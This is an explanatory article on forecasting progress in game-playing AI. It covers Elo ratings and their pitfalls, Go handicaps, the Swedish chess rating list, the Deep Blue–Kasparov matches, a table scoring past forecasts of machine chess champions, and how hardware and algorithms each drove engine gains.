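# Forecasting Progress in Game-Playing AI, and Whether One Domain Predicts Another

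## How the strength of game-playing machines is measured

Game-playing AI is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to play games such as chess, Go and poker. The field is nearly as old as the computer. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, presented a design for a chess program in 1949. In 1952 Alan Turing worked through another chess program by hand, taking about half an hour per move, because the computer of the day could not run it. Since the 1990s, programs have overtaken the best human players at checkers, chess, Othello, Go and some forms of poker. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the leading Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016. People have tried to forecast these events and have used them to forecast the progress of AI as a whole.

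*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing AI, gives several reasons for using games in AI research. A game is a small world with explicit rules, so researchers can study reasoning without the complications of real life and can repeat their experiments. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Kronrod called chess the fruit fly of artificial intelligence for much the same reason. A game also has a clear winner, and many people already play it seriously, so a program's results against them place it on a scale from novice to world champion.

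### The Elo rating

The usual scale is the Elo rating, which the Hungarian-American physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player has a number, and the difference D between two players' numbers gives the expected score of the higher-rated one:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. For two equal players, D is 0, the power of ten is 1, and the expected score is 1/2, or 0.50. For a gap of 200 points, the power of ten is about 0.316 and the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.316, or 0.76. For 400 points, the power of ten is 0.1 and the expected score is 1/1.1, or 0.91. Every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), publishes a table with nearly the same values of 0.50, 0.76 and 0.92. The last figure differs because FIDE still uses Elo's original bell curve, while the formula above is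 a logistic curve.

An expected score differs from the chance of winning because a draw counts as half a win. A score of 0.76 over a hundred games could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. In chess, Plaat puts a beginner's rating at around 800, a middling player's at 1600 and a professional's at 2400.

After each game, a player's rating changes by a fixed factor times the difference between the actual and expected scores. FIDE sets the factor at 10 for players who have reached 2400, so such a player gains about 2.4 points for beating someone rated 200 points lower and loses about 7.6 for losing to them. Researchers who test programs often fit all the ratings at once to a table of results instead of updating them after each game.

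### Why two ratings may not be comparable

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every player on a list leaves each prediction unchanged. Somebody therefore has to choose an anchor, a player or level of play whose rating is fixed in advance. Perfect play is an ideal anchor for small versions of the board game Hex. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) sets it at zero, since a program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards of up to nine by nine. Chess and Go have no perfect player available, so their lists rely on human ratings.

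When all the players on a rating list are machines, their ratings can fall out of line with human ratings. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against one another on standard hardware. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies past technological progress, relies on the association's list. The Chess Programming Wiki records several adjustments the association made to the whole list to keep it in line with human ratings, including cuts of about 70 points in 1989 and another 100 in 2000. The association made the 2000 cut because the top programs were rated too high compared with people. It lowered every program's rating by 100 points, although none of the programs played any differently.

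Ratings from different human lists are not directly comparable either. The chess server Lichess warns that a rating compares players only within one pool. The English Chess Federation's *Rating FAQs* gives a conversion to FIDE ratings (multiply by 0.6 and add 700, up to 1750, with parity above that) but acknowledges that no fit is ideal. The multiplication means that the lower part of one list is stretched relative to the other as well as shifted. In a forum thread, *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating*, one poster put the chess program Zahak at about 2400 in fast games on Lichess and at 3270 on CCRL, a list for programs. The hardware was not identical, but a gap of almost 900 points is too large to ignore. A forecaster who takes the champion's rating from one list and the machine's from another may be wrong by years about when the machine will overtake the champion.

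A program's rating also depends on its hardware and thinking time. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) introduced AlphaGo in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, and rated it at 2890 on a single machine with 8 graphics processors and at 3140 when it ran on 176. They anchored their scale to the published rating of one human professional, Fan Hui, and linked their programs to human players through ten games against him, of which AlphaGo won eight. The formula fits those games well, since the 232 points between AlphaGo's 3140 and Fan Hui's 2908 predict a score of 0.79. But ten games against one person are limited evidence of how the programs' ratings compare with those of human players in general.

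All of this assumes that a single number can describe a player. Rock-paper-scissors shows how that can fail. If one player always chooses rock, another paper and a third scissors, and all meet equally often, they end up with equal ratings, so the formula predicts an even score in games that one side always wins. If the rock player mostly meets the scissors player, the rock player's rating rises. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proved that when who is likely to beat whom forms a cycle like this, the estimated ratings depend on who plays whom.

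Even when there are no circles of players who each beat the next, the Elo formula can mislead, because it assumes that differences in strength add up. If A scores 0.76 against B, and B scores 0.76 against C, the formula predicts that A will score 0.91 against C, but the actual score may differ. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, proved that Elo fails to rank players correctly in some simple games where a correct ranking exists. Their alternative predicted results in real games significantly better than Elo did. This problem may matter little for players of similar strength who meet often, but it matters more when someone uses a chain of intermediate opponents to compare a champion with a program the champion has never played.

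### Go ranks and handicap stones

Elo ratings work worst when one side wins every game, because the formula then gives no figure for the rating gap. FIDE's regulations call the gap indeterminate in that case and enter 800 points as a stand-in. AlphaGo won 494 of its 495 games without a handicap against other Go programs. If a single opponent had played all of them, the formula would put the gap at about 1,080 points, and a second loss in those 495 games would have cut it to about 960.

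Go players have long used handicaps to measure differences in strength. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. When one player is weaker, that player takes Black and starts with extra stones on the board. The gap in strength is measured by the number of extra stones needed for each player to win half the games.

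The traditional ranks follow the same idea. Student ranks, called kyu, count down from about 30 for someone who has just learned the rules to 1 for a solid amateur. Amateur master ranks, called dan, count up from 1 to 7, and professionals have a separate dan scale from 1 to 9. Among amateurs, one rank is worth roughly one stone, so a 3 dan who gives a 1 dan two stones should win about half the time. Professional ranks are only perhaps a quarter to a third of a stone apart.

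Go ranks correspond only loosely to rating points. The European Go Federation's *EGF Official ratings system* places an average 1 dan at 2100 and spaces the amateur grades 100 points apart, but its points are not equivalent to chess rating points. Its formula gives a player with a 100-point lead an expected score of about 0.56 between two near-beginners, 0.65 between a 2 dan and a 1 dan, and 0.75 between a 7 dan and a 6 dan. Strong players turn a small edge into a win more reliably. On the scale in the AlphaGo paper, one amateur dan corresponds to roughly 230 points.

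Silver and colleagues gave some of AlphaGo's rivals four handicap stones to measure how much stronger AlphaGo was. The values in the last column below are calculated from the ratings using the Elo formula, with AlphaGo rated at 2890.

| Program | Rating, even games | Rating with four stones | AlphaGo's wins when giving four stones | Score the ratings predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 1929 | 2526 | 77% | 89% |
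| Zen | 1888 | 2413 | 86% | 94% |
| Pachi | 1298 | 1756 | 99% | nearly 100% |

Without a handicap, AlphaGo was almost certain to beat all three programs. Giving them four stones lowered its win rates enough to tell the opponents apart. The stones were worth between about 460 and 600 rating points, and were worth most to the strongest program. A single rating per player is an approximation, and AlphaGo won less often than the ratings predict in every row. The handicap was also slightly smaller than four stones in a Go club. AlphaGo had learned the game with 7.5 points of compensation for White, who moves second, and Silver and colleagues kept that compensation in the handicap games. By their reckoning, this made four stones equal to three free moves, instead of three and a half under the usual rules.

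In the years when no Go program could beat a professional in an even game, handicaps tracked the gap between them. Results from even games would have shown only losses. Wikipedia's *Computer Go* lists a win by the program MogoTW with seven handicap stones. In 2012 Zen beat the 9-dan professional Takemiya Masaki with five stones and then with four, and in 2013 Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, also 9 dan, with four.

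### Three kinds of player

An engine is a program built to play a particular game, and the oldest type combines search with an evaluation function written by people. The search plays out possible continuations to a certain depth. The evaluation function then scores the position at the end of each line by rules of thumb, which in chess include the balance of pieces, the number of legal moves and control of the centre. The program works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side will choose its own best move, a procedure called minimax. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning skips lines that cannot change the answer. Deep Blue was an engine of this type. The method suits chess because a typical position has about 35 legal moves and captures immediately change the piece count. Go has about 250 legal moves, and nobody found a quick rule for telling who is ahead, so Go engines of this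 type never got beyond amateur level. "Hand-made" is a slightly loose label for this type, because Michael Buro's Othello program Logistello had over a million numerical parameters, which Buro fitted statistically.

AlphaGo and its successors use neural networks, which are large adjustable functions that improve with examples. One network suggests promising moves and another estimates who will win. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses both to choose a move. It simulates many lines of play, each time following moves that have done well so far or that the first network rates highly and the search has seldom tried. It evaluates the position it reaches, updates the average evaluation of each move along the path, and finally picks the move it has visited most. AlphaGo's first network learned from about 30 million positions in human games and then improved through self-play, or playing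 against versions of itself. The later AlphaZero learned its move choices and evaluations entirely from self-play (Silver, 2017). TD-Gammon had used self-play much earlier, reaching world-class backgammon in 1992 with a small network, some hand-made features and a little search.

A general language model, the technology behind chatbots, is a neural network trained to continue text from a huge, mixed collection, usually with further training afterwards. It is not built for games, but it can receive a game as a list of moves and write its own move in reply. It has no dedicated search over positions, although it can reason in writing before it answers, and if it has access to a computer, it may write a search program or call an engine. Its strength is hard to measure because testers must decide whether a model that produces an illegal move forfeits the game or gets another try, and whether to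 allow outside tools. A single model can attempt chess, Go and tax questions, whereas a conventional engine, as Plaat observes, solves only one problem.

### Three questions for a forecaster

The most common forecast is the date of a milestone, such as the first win over a world champion in a match. On a rating scale, this is when the best program's rating equals the champion's. Predicting the date requires a trend as well as ratings for the program and the champion from the same list. In the AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues report one such forecast, the belief that a Go program was at least a decade away from beating a professional.

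A forecast can be right about the year a program overtakes the human champion and badly wrong about the score of their match. A program 50 rating points above the champion should score about 3.4 points on average in a six-game match, and one 400 rating points above should score about 5.5. The score the public sees depends on how fast programs are improving and when someone arranges the match.

Ratings can't show what a result in one domain, meaning one game or one kind of task, implies for another, because points in chess can't be converted into points in Go, let alone into skill at medicine. Yet much of the interest in these matches has rested on what they imply for other domains. AI Impacts notes that some people have long taken skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence, and quotes Shannon's hope that chess would serve as a wedge for attacking more significant problems. Silver and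 colleagues ended their paper with a similar hope for other tasks that had seemed out of reach. Plaat offers a reason to be wary of the inference. When a machine does something that would take a very clever person, onlookers readily assume that it will do well elsewhere too, because a clever person would.

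## Chess progress up to Deep Blue, and the forecasts made of it

Chess has one of the longest rating records of any game that machines have mastered, which makes it a good test of whether extending a trend produces accurate forecasts. Most of that record comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), whose members tested programs from 1984 until the end of 2023.

### The Swedish rating list

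The SSDF explained its methods in an FAQ written in about 1995. Members tested programs at home on their own computers, and the association took no results from anyone with a commercial interest in computer chess. A normal test was a 20-game match between two programs on separate machines, at the tournament pace of 40 moves in two hours. Testers tried to play each new program against old ones as well as current rivals, because its programmer might have tuned its opening moves to beat those rivals. By the end of 1994, 132 testers had played more than 40,000 games. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) gives a total of 162,991 games by 435 computers.

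Twenty games give only a rough measure of a program's strength. The association had once thought 40 games between two programs was a lot, but found that two equal programs could produce a score of 28–12, which the Elo formula converts into a gap of about 147 points. In early 1995 it gave the program Genius 3.0 a rating of 2440, with a 95 percent range of about 50 points either way. The leader's rating in any given year is also likely to be a little too high, because the program at the top of an uncertain list has probably been lucky as well as strong. Highly rated programs should therefore be expected to lose points as they play more games. The association had noticed that the programs that lost points this way were mostly those with high ratings, but put it down to pure chance.

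These errors are small compared with the trend. Katja Grace (2013) found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that the leader's rating rose fairly smoothly between 1985 and 2007, by 50 points a year. The table below splits the year-end figures into shorter periods and continues them to the end of the list.

| Period | Leader's rating, start and end | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–1997 | 1827 to 2418 | 49 |
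| 1997–2007 | 2418 to 2935 | 52 |
| 2007–2013 | 2935 to 3241 | 51 |
| 2013–2020 | 3241 to 3573 | 47 |
| 2020–2023 | 3573 to 3586 | 4 |

The average rate of improvement barely changes for 35 years, though individual years vary. The leader's rating did not change in 1986 and rose by 134 points in 1999. After 2020 the rise almost stops. Kenneth Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* had already described one way this could happen. If a strong engine can draw a certain share of its games against any opponent, even a perfect player's rating can exceed the engine's by only a limited amount.

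AI Impacts searched the same record for jumps equal to ten or more years of progress at the trend rate, which is about 500 points on this list. It found none between 1984 and 2018.

The ratings in this record have changed since the old forecasts were made. The SSDF rated Genius 3.0 at 2440 in early 1995, but the year-end record that Grace and AI Impacts used lists the best program of 1995 at 2306. The association's later cuts to the whole list, such as the 100 points in 2000, probably explain most of the difference. A forecaster who used the list in 1995 would therefore have started more than 130 points too high and, even with the right slope, would have expected machines to catch the champion two or three years too soon.

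### The jump of 2008

The largest irregularity came in 2008, when the top program's rating rose by 303 points in one year, about six years of progress at the usual rate. One year of that progress was expected, and AI Impacts puts the discontinuity at four years, measured against its own linear trend.

In 2008 the SSDF, which had tested its leading programs on a 1.2 GHz Athlon processor since 2001, moved to a 2.4 GHz machine with four cores. At the same time, a new program, Deep Rybka 3, replaced Rybka 2.3.1 at the top of its list. Grace separated the two effects using two other rating lists, CCRL and CEGT, which kept the same hardware and still showed a large jump when Rybka 3 arrived. The average program on the SSDF list gained 120 points when the hardware changed, roughly the amount by which the SSDF jump exceeded the other two. Subtracting this gain from the SSDF jump leaves about 180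 points for the new program, still more than three years of ordinary progress.

The hardware part of the jump came from the way the SSDF ran its tests. Home computers had become faster every year since 2001, but the list reflected seven years of that improvement all at once. The top program's rating then stayed almost flat until 2013, which brought it back to the earlier trend of about 50 points a year. Grace, writing at the end of that period, saw a large jump followed by no progress. It would have been wrong to conclude in 2008 that progress had sped up, and also wrong to conclude in 2013 that it had ended, since the top rating rose another 332 points by 2020.

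### Deep Blue against Kasparov

The Swedish list covered machines that its members could own or borrow, so Deep Blue never appeared on it. At the end of 1997 its top program was HIARCS 6.0, rated 2418 on an ordinary Pentium. Deep Blue came from a line of special-purpose machines that began as a graduate project at Carnegie Mellon University. Its predecessor, Deep Thought, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988 and lost both games of a short match against Kasparov in 1989. Most of the team then moved to IBM to build a much faster successor.

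The dates of the matches depended on when the team had a machine ready and when IBM and Kasparov could agree to play, not on a championship cycle. The team's expected dates slipped several times. In 1990 it expected the new machine to play its first game in 1992. A few years later it hoped to meet Kasparov in early or mid-1994. The first match took place in Philadelphia in February 1996, and Kasparov won it 4–2. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws.

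IBM had upgraded the machine heavily between the two matches. The 1997 version used 480 custom chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second, roughly twice as many as the version that lost. The team had also redesigned the chips to consider more features of each position. By the SSDF's rule of thumb, doubling a program's speed adds about 70 rating points. The change in the score between the two matches corresponds to about 180 points, from 120 below Kasparov to 58 above. Some of the remaining 110 points may come from better evaluation, and some may be luck, because six games is a very small sample.

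If two players are exactly equal and draw half their games, each will win about 39 percent of six-game matches. On the same kind of model, a player 100 rating points weaker than the opponent will win the match about one time in ten, and a player 100 points stronger will fail to win it nearly one time in four. The 1997 result therefore makes it very unlikely that Deep Blue was several hundred points weaker than Kasparov, but it can't show which was the better player. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) makes the same point, and dates superhuman chess to 2006, when a program on the Swedish list first passed Kasparov's record rating of 2851.

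Kasparov may also have played below his usual strength. According to an essay in the Washington Examiner, he went on the defensive after Deep Blue won the second game in a surprisingly human style, and he later admitted he had lost the will to fight. Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, has tried to measure the effect. Regan's method compares a player's moves, regardless of the games' results, with the choices of a strong engine, Rybka 3. It then converts the accuracy of those moves into a rating, using thousands of games by players of known strength. In the blog post *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), Regan put Kasparov about 200 rating points below his usual form against Deep Blue.

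If that estimate is right, Deep Blue performed 58 points better than a Kasparov who was playing 200 points below normal, so it would have been about 142 points weaker than Kasparov at full strength. He would then have been expected to win by about 4.2–1.8, much like the result of the year before.

But the estimate is rough. Regan rates Kasparov's play in 1997 at 2585, plus or minus 260 points, and the top of that range is close to Kasparov's normal level. The figures for the 1996 match also weaken the case that Kasparov lost in 1997 because his play collapsed.

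| Match | Deep Blue's score | Rating of Deep Blue's moves | Rating of Kasparov's moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 2 out of 6 | 2915 ± 200 | 2610 ± 235 |
| 1997 | 3½ out of 6 | 2850 ± 190 | 2585 ± 260 |

By this measure, Kasparov played about equally badly in both matches, though he won one of them comfortably, and the upgraded machine played no better than the old one. Regan warns that the method measures a player's accuracy more than the problems they set for their opponent. A player who steers for positions that machines handle badly could win with moves that Rybka 3 scores poorly.

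More games would have better shown whether Deep Blue was stronger than Kasparov, but IBM closed the project and there was no third match. Kasparov wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, in The New York Review of Books, that he had liked his chances in a 1998 rematch with better preparation. Results over the next few years suggest that this was reasonable. Vladimir Kramnik, his successor as champion, drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew with Deep Junior and another version of Fritz in 2003. Computers then pulled ahead, with Hydra beating the English grandmaster Michael Adams 5½–½ in 2005 and Deep Fritz beating Kramnik 4–2 in 2006.

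The 1997 match became famous because it was the first that a reigning world champion lost to a computer at standard tournament speed, but Deep Blue's rating was in line with the earlier trend. Deep Thought was rated 2552 in the summer of 1990, and seven years of gains at 40 to 50 points a year would give a rating between about 2830 and 2900. Regan's figure for Deep Blue is 2850. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, plotted a steady climb from 800 in 1956 to just over 2700 in 1997, or about 46 points a year. The trend happened to have reached Kasparov's rating by the time IBM was ready to play. Had he been rated 100 points lower, computers improving at the same rate would probably have beaten him about two years earlier, if someone had arranged a match.

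### Forecasts of a machine champion

The best-known forecast, and one of the worst, came from the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell. In a 1957 talk, published the following year, they predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it. They based the forecast on the speed of recent research, as shown in the long excerpt in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), on the blog Conversable Economist. By their own account, several computers knew the rudiments of chess at the time. The forecast fell due in 1967, thirty years before Deep Blue's win.

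Simon never gave up his chess prediction. When L. Stephen Coles, an AI researcher, asked him about it in the 1960s, Simon replied that the ten-year forecast had assumed far more people would work on the problem. In an email exchange titled *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he was ready to make them again. Simon may have been right about the effort, but the only condition in the prediction was about the rules, and a forecast that depends on an unspecified amount of effort is of little use to someone who wants a date.

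John McCarthy, another founder of AI, made the next forecast in 1968, when he told David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy bet £500 that it would not. Others joined McCarthy's side, though accounts differ on who they were. Levy won the bet in 1978 by defeating the program CHESS 4.7. According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, he had seen no point in playing a formal match before 1977 because the programs were too weak. Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in 1989. McCarthy's forecast was about eleven years too early, even though Levy was a much easier opponent than the world champion. Levy was right, but his bet did not predict when a machine would win.

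Chess players could also err by underestimating computers. In January 1988 a journalist asked Kasparov whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered, "No way." Ten months later the grandmaster Bent Larsen lost to Deep Thought. Kasparov conceded to Deep Thought's builders that a machine searching a billion positions a second might beat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" The builders, who report both remarks in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), expected their next machine to beat him "perhaps as soon as 1992", which was five years too early.

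Their forecast also extended a measured trend. In the 1970s, programmers had found that each additional ply of search (one more move by one side) added about 200 rating points. Looking one ply deeper takes about six times as much calculation. The new machine was to be a thousand times faster, enough for nearly four more plies, so the team added 800 points to Deep Thought's rating and arrived at 3400. The forecast was too high because the 1997 machine reached only a fifth of the planned speed and because extra plies added less at higher levels of play. Coles estimated that, above master strength, each ply added about 100 points. With that figure and the speed Deep Blue actually reached, the same arithmetic gives about 2860, very close to Regan's estimate.

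Other experts drew the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. Hans Berliner, who led the rival HiTech project, and three colleagues argued in 1990 that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not reach championship level in the foreseeable future. One of those colleagues, Murray Campbell, was also on the Deep Thought team and signed its forecast. Regan places the outcome between the two projections. Deep Blue's builders also added chess knowledge, so its victory doesn't strictly refute Berliner.

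The inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast further ahead and more accurately. A chronology in his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, reproduced by Kurzweil Technologies, lists a computer as world chess champion under the year 2000. In a February 1993 magazine column, which he republished in 2024 as *The virtual book revisited*, he forecast that this would happen "by the end of the decade". He compared HiTech's rating of 2400 in 1990 with the champion's 2800. To close that gap in ten years, machines had to gain 40 points a year on the champion, though Kurzweil does not give this calculation himself.

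In *Computer Chess*, a Dr. Dobb's article that Grace dates to 1994, Coles fitted one line to the ratings of the best programs, which rose by 40 points a year, and another to those of the best humans, which rose by about 2. The lines crossed at a rating of about 2820 in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

Coles then revised this forecast, concluding that the real date might be 1994, because IBM was building a machine with a thousand processors and some speculated that it would reach a rating of 3400. His original extrapolation proved correct, so adjusting for the news from IBM made his forecast three years too early.

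Some of that accuracy was luck. Coles's line passes through about 2660 in 1993, but the article gives the best program of the time a rating of just over 2550. A line starting from the program's own rating would close the gap in about 2000. The stated tolerance of 10 rating points was far too narrow.

| Forecaster | Year made | Event | Forecast date | Actual date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
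| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Machine is world champion | 1967 | 1997 | 30 years too early |
| McCarthy | 1968 | Program beats Levy | 1978 | 1989 | 11 years too early |
| Kasparov | 1988 | Program beats a grandmaster | 2000 or later | 1988 | At least 11 years too late |
| Kurzweil | 1990 | Machine is world champion | 2000 | 1997 | 3 years too late |
| Deep Thought team | 1990 | Machine beats Kasparov | 1992 | 1997 | 5 years too early |
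| Coles, from ratings | 1994 | Machine passes best human | 1997 | 1997 | Less than a year |
| Coles, adjusted | 1994 | Machine passes best human | 1994 | 1997 | 3 years too early |

The forecasts that relied on judgement missed by a decade or more, and those that used ratings missed by five years or less. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because most of the ratings forecasts were made in the 1990s, when the event was close and a large error was harder to make. Simon and Newell could not have extended a ratings trend in 1957, because there were hardly any chess programs to rate and FIDE didn't adopt Elo ratings until around 1970.

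By 1968 it might have been possible to make a rough forecast from the program MacHack, which had reached the level of an average tournament player, about 1500, in 1966. If programs gained 40 to 50 points a year, one would reach Levy's level of roughly 2400 between 1984 and 1989, and a champion's 2800 between 1992 and 1999. Both events happened within those ranges. But nobody in 1968 knew how fast programs would improve, because there were only a few years of results to measure the rate from.

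A fairer test uses only ratings from before the forecast. Between 1985 and 1997 the top rating on the Swedish SSDF list rose by 49 points a year, and at the end of 1997 it was 433 points below Kasparov's later record of 2851. At that rate, it would have reached 2851 in just under nine years, in the autumn of 2006. Rybka passed 2900 on the list that June. The test slightly favours the method because the ratings include corrections the SSDF made later. With the higher ratings published in the mid-1990s, the same trend would have reached 2851 two or three years earlier, which is still a smaller error than in any of the forecasts made by judgement alone.

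## How computing power, algorithms and effort set the rate of improvement

The best chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year for 35 years, while computer speed doubled every couple of years. The steady rating gains are consistent with exponential growth in speed because a program has to multiply the amount it calculates to gain a fixed number of points.

### From computing power to rating points

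Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a program or choose its moves. A traditional chess engine uses nearly all of its compute for search. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so without pruning, searching one ply deeper would multiply the work by about 35. Alpha-beta pruning can cut a search to about the square root of its full size, as Regan explains, so an extra ply takes only about six times as much calculation.

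A program on a computer six times as fast can therefore look one ply deeper, and one on a computer 36 times as fast can look two plies deeper. Doubling the speed adds about 0.39 of a ply. If each ply is worth 200 rating points, as early experiments suggested, a doubling is worth about 77 points. The general relation is

R = a + b·log₂(C)

where R is the rating, C is the compute, a is the rating at one unit of compute and b is the number of points gained per doubling.

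Suppose that b, the rating gain from each doubling of compute, is 70 points, and that a program has a rating of 2000 with one unit of compute. Its rating rises to 2070 with two units, 2140 with four and 2700 with 1,024, which is ten doublings. The first 70-point gain requires one extra unit, while the last requires 512. If computers double in speed every two years, the program gains 35 points a year without any change to its code. If they double every 18 months, it gains about 47.

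### What an extra ply is worth

The formula gives a straight line only if each extra ply adds the same number of points, which has to be tested by experiment. Ken Thompson did this with his chess machine Belle, playing versions against each other that differed only in how far they looked ahead. In results published in 1982, each extra ply added 246 points on average for depths of three to eight plies. A second experiment, with Joseph Condon, gave 217. Other researchers later found averages between 195 and 232 with four more programs.

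Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, reviewed these results and concluded that the matches were far too short to show whether the gain per ply was constant. Belle's matches had 20 games each. By Heinz's method, a score of 15 out of 20 is compatible with a rating gap anywhere from about 40 to nearly 480 points. Heinz calculated that each match needed at least 1,000 games, and ran 14,650 games between versions of Fritz 6, one of the strongest programs of the time.

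| Depths compared, in plies | Deeper version wins | Draws | Deeper version loses | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 55% | 36% | 10% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 44% | 45% | 11% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 41% | 48% | 10% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 38% | 51% | 10% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 36% | 52% | 12% | 84 |

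The value of an extra ply fell by half between the second row and the last. As depth increased, the deeper version won less often and drew more, while losing about as often. Stronger players make fewer mistakes that an opponent can turn into a win, so looking further ahead decides fewer games.

Under the Elo formula, draws can put a low ceiling on ratings. If an engine can draw half its games against a perfect player and loses the rest, the perfect player's rating is only 191 points higher. If it can draw just one game in ten, the gap is about 510 points.

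The number of points per doubling, b, therefore falls as compute rises. Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong who has run many such tests, put the gain at about 300 points per doubling for engines with very little compute, falling to about 30 after about ten doublings. The usual figure of 70 applies in between, where engines normally ran. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021), halving the thinking time of the engine Stockfish 8 from 90 to 45 seconds lowered its strength by only 14 points, though that match had just 100 games.

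If every engine's curve flattens like this, faster computers alone can't explain the long straight line in the chess record. The record follows the best program of each year rather than a single program such as Fritz 6. As engines' gains shrank, programmers kept replacing them with new ones that made better use of the same compute.

### Hardware and algorithms in six fields

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Katja Grace tried to measure how much these better programs contributed. She collected records from game playing, logic puzzles, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Where possible, she estimated the effect of faster hardware and subtracted it from the total improvement. She concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware, or between a third and a half of the total.

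In chess and Go, the evidence was consistent with an even split between hardware and algorithms, but the chess estimate depends heavily on how many rating points a doubling in speed is assumed to add. If a doubling adds 70 points and happens every two years, hardware supplies 35 of the 50 points gained each year. The Swedish list's move to new computers in 2008 suggests a much lower value. The average program gained 120 points, but after allowing for the extra cores and a new 64-bit operating system, Grace had between 0 and 30 points left for the doubling in processor speed. In that range, hardware would supply at most 15 of the 50 points.

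Comparisons on equal hardware avoid this problem. Grace found that the best engine of 2013 was 256 points stronger than Rybka 1.1, the best of 2006, on the same number of processors. That is about 37 points a year from software alone. She also rejected an older calculation by David Levy and Monroe Newborn, which matched the rise in ratings between 1978 and 1989 to the extra plies that faster hardware allowed, at 200 points per ply. This implied that software had contributed almost nothing in eleven years, which she thought implausible.

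The other fields varied widely:

- **Logic puzzles.** Programs for Boolean satisfiability, which look for a way to make a set of logical conditions all true, improved by 5 to 15 percent a year in competitions.
- **Operations research.** Programs for mixed integer programming, used in planning and scheduling, roughly doubled in speed each year on fixed hardware. For one class of linear programming problems, better algorithms gave a 3,300-fold speedup while hardware gave 1,600-fold.
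- **Physics simulation.** Software and hardware contributed about equally.
- **Factoring.** The largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but the computing time spent on the records also grew about 10,000-fold, so Grace could not separate the two causes.
- **Machine learning.** Gains in percentage accuracy shrank steeply. Programs that analyse the grammar of sentences went from 60–77 percent accuracy in 1989 to 90 percent in 1992, and had reached only 93 percent by 2008.

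Some of these examples probably overstate typical progress, as Grace warns. The physics figures came from a report that argued for funding large simulations. Logic-puzzle programs improved much faster on problems that researchers picked afterwards to illustrate progress than they did in competitions. The range of 50 to 100 percent is best read as a rough summary of a few well-measured fields.

### Old engines on new computers, and new engines on old ones

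Comparing chess engines on equal hardware still requires choosing the hardware, and that choice may affect the result. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised this problem in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021). A modern engine may use methods that help only with a great deal of calculation. Engines from the 1990s were not designed for modern computers, so they may do badly on them for reasons that have little to do with their programmers' skill. Christiano therefore divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers.

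To separate the effects, he proposed two matches and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing version of the experiment. The first would run the old engine on its original computer and measure the least compute the new engine needs to beat it. The second would run the new engine on its own computer and measure how much compute the old engine needs to catch up. If the new engine needed only a hundredth of the old computer's power, and the old engine needed 10,000 times the new computer's power, then software would have become 100 times more efficient at the old level of play and 10,000 times more efficient at the new one. The difference between those two gains would reflect adaptation.

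*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) had already reported something close to the match on old hardware. Hippke played Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine, against slower versions of itself and against older engines, and converted the number of positions it searched into the speeds of past computers. Stockfish 8 fell to Kasparov's rating of 2850 at about 68 million instructions per second, and an ordinary desktop processor from 1994 could run at 70 million. With 2016 software, a home computer could therefore have matched Kasparov three years before IBM did so with 480 custom chips. Stockfish 8's largest advantage over older engines was equivalent to 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. Hippke did not reduce the memory to match the old machines, which probably overstates the new engine's strength a little.

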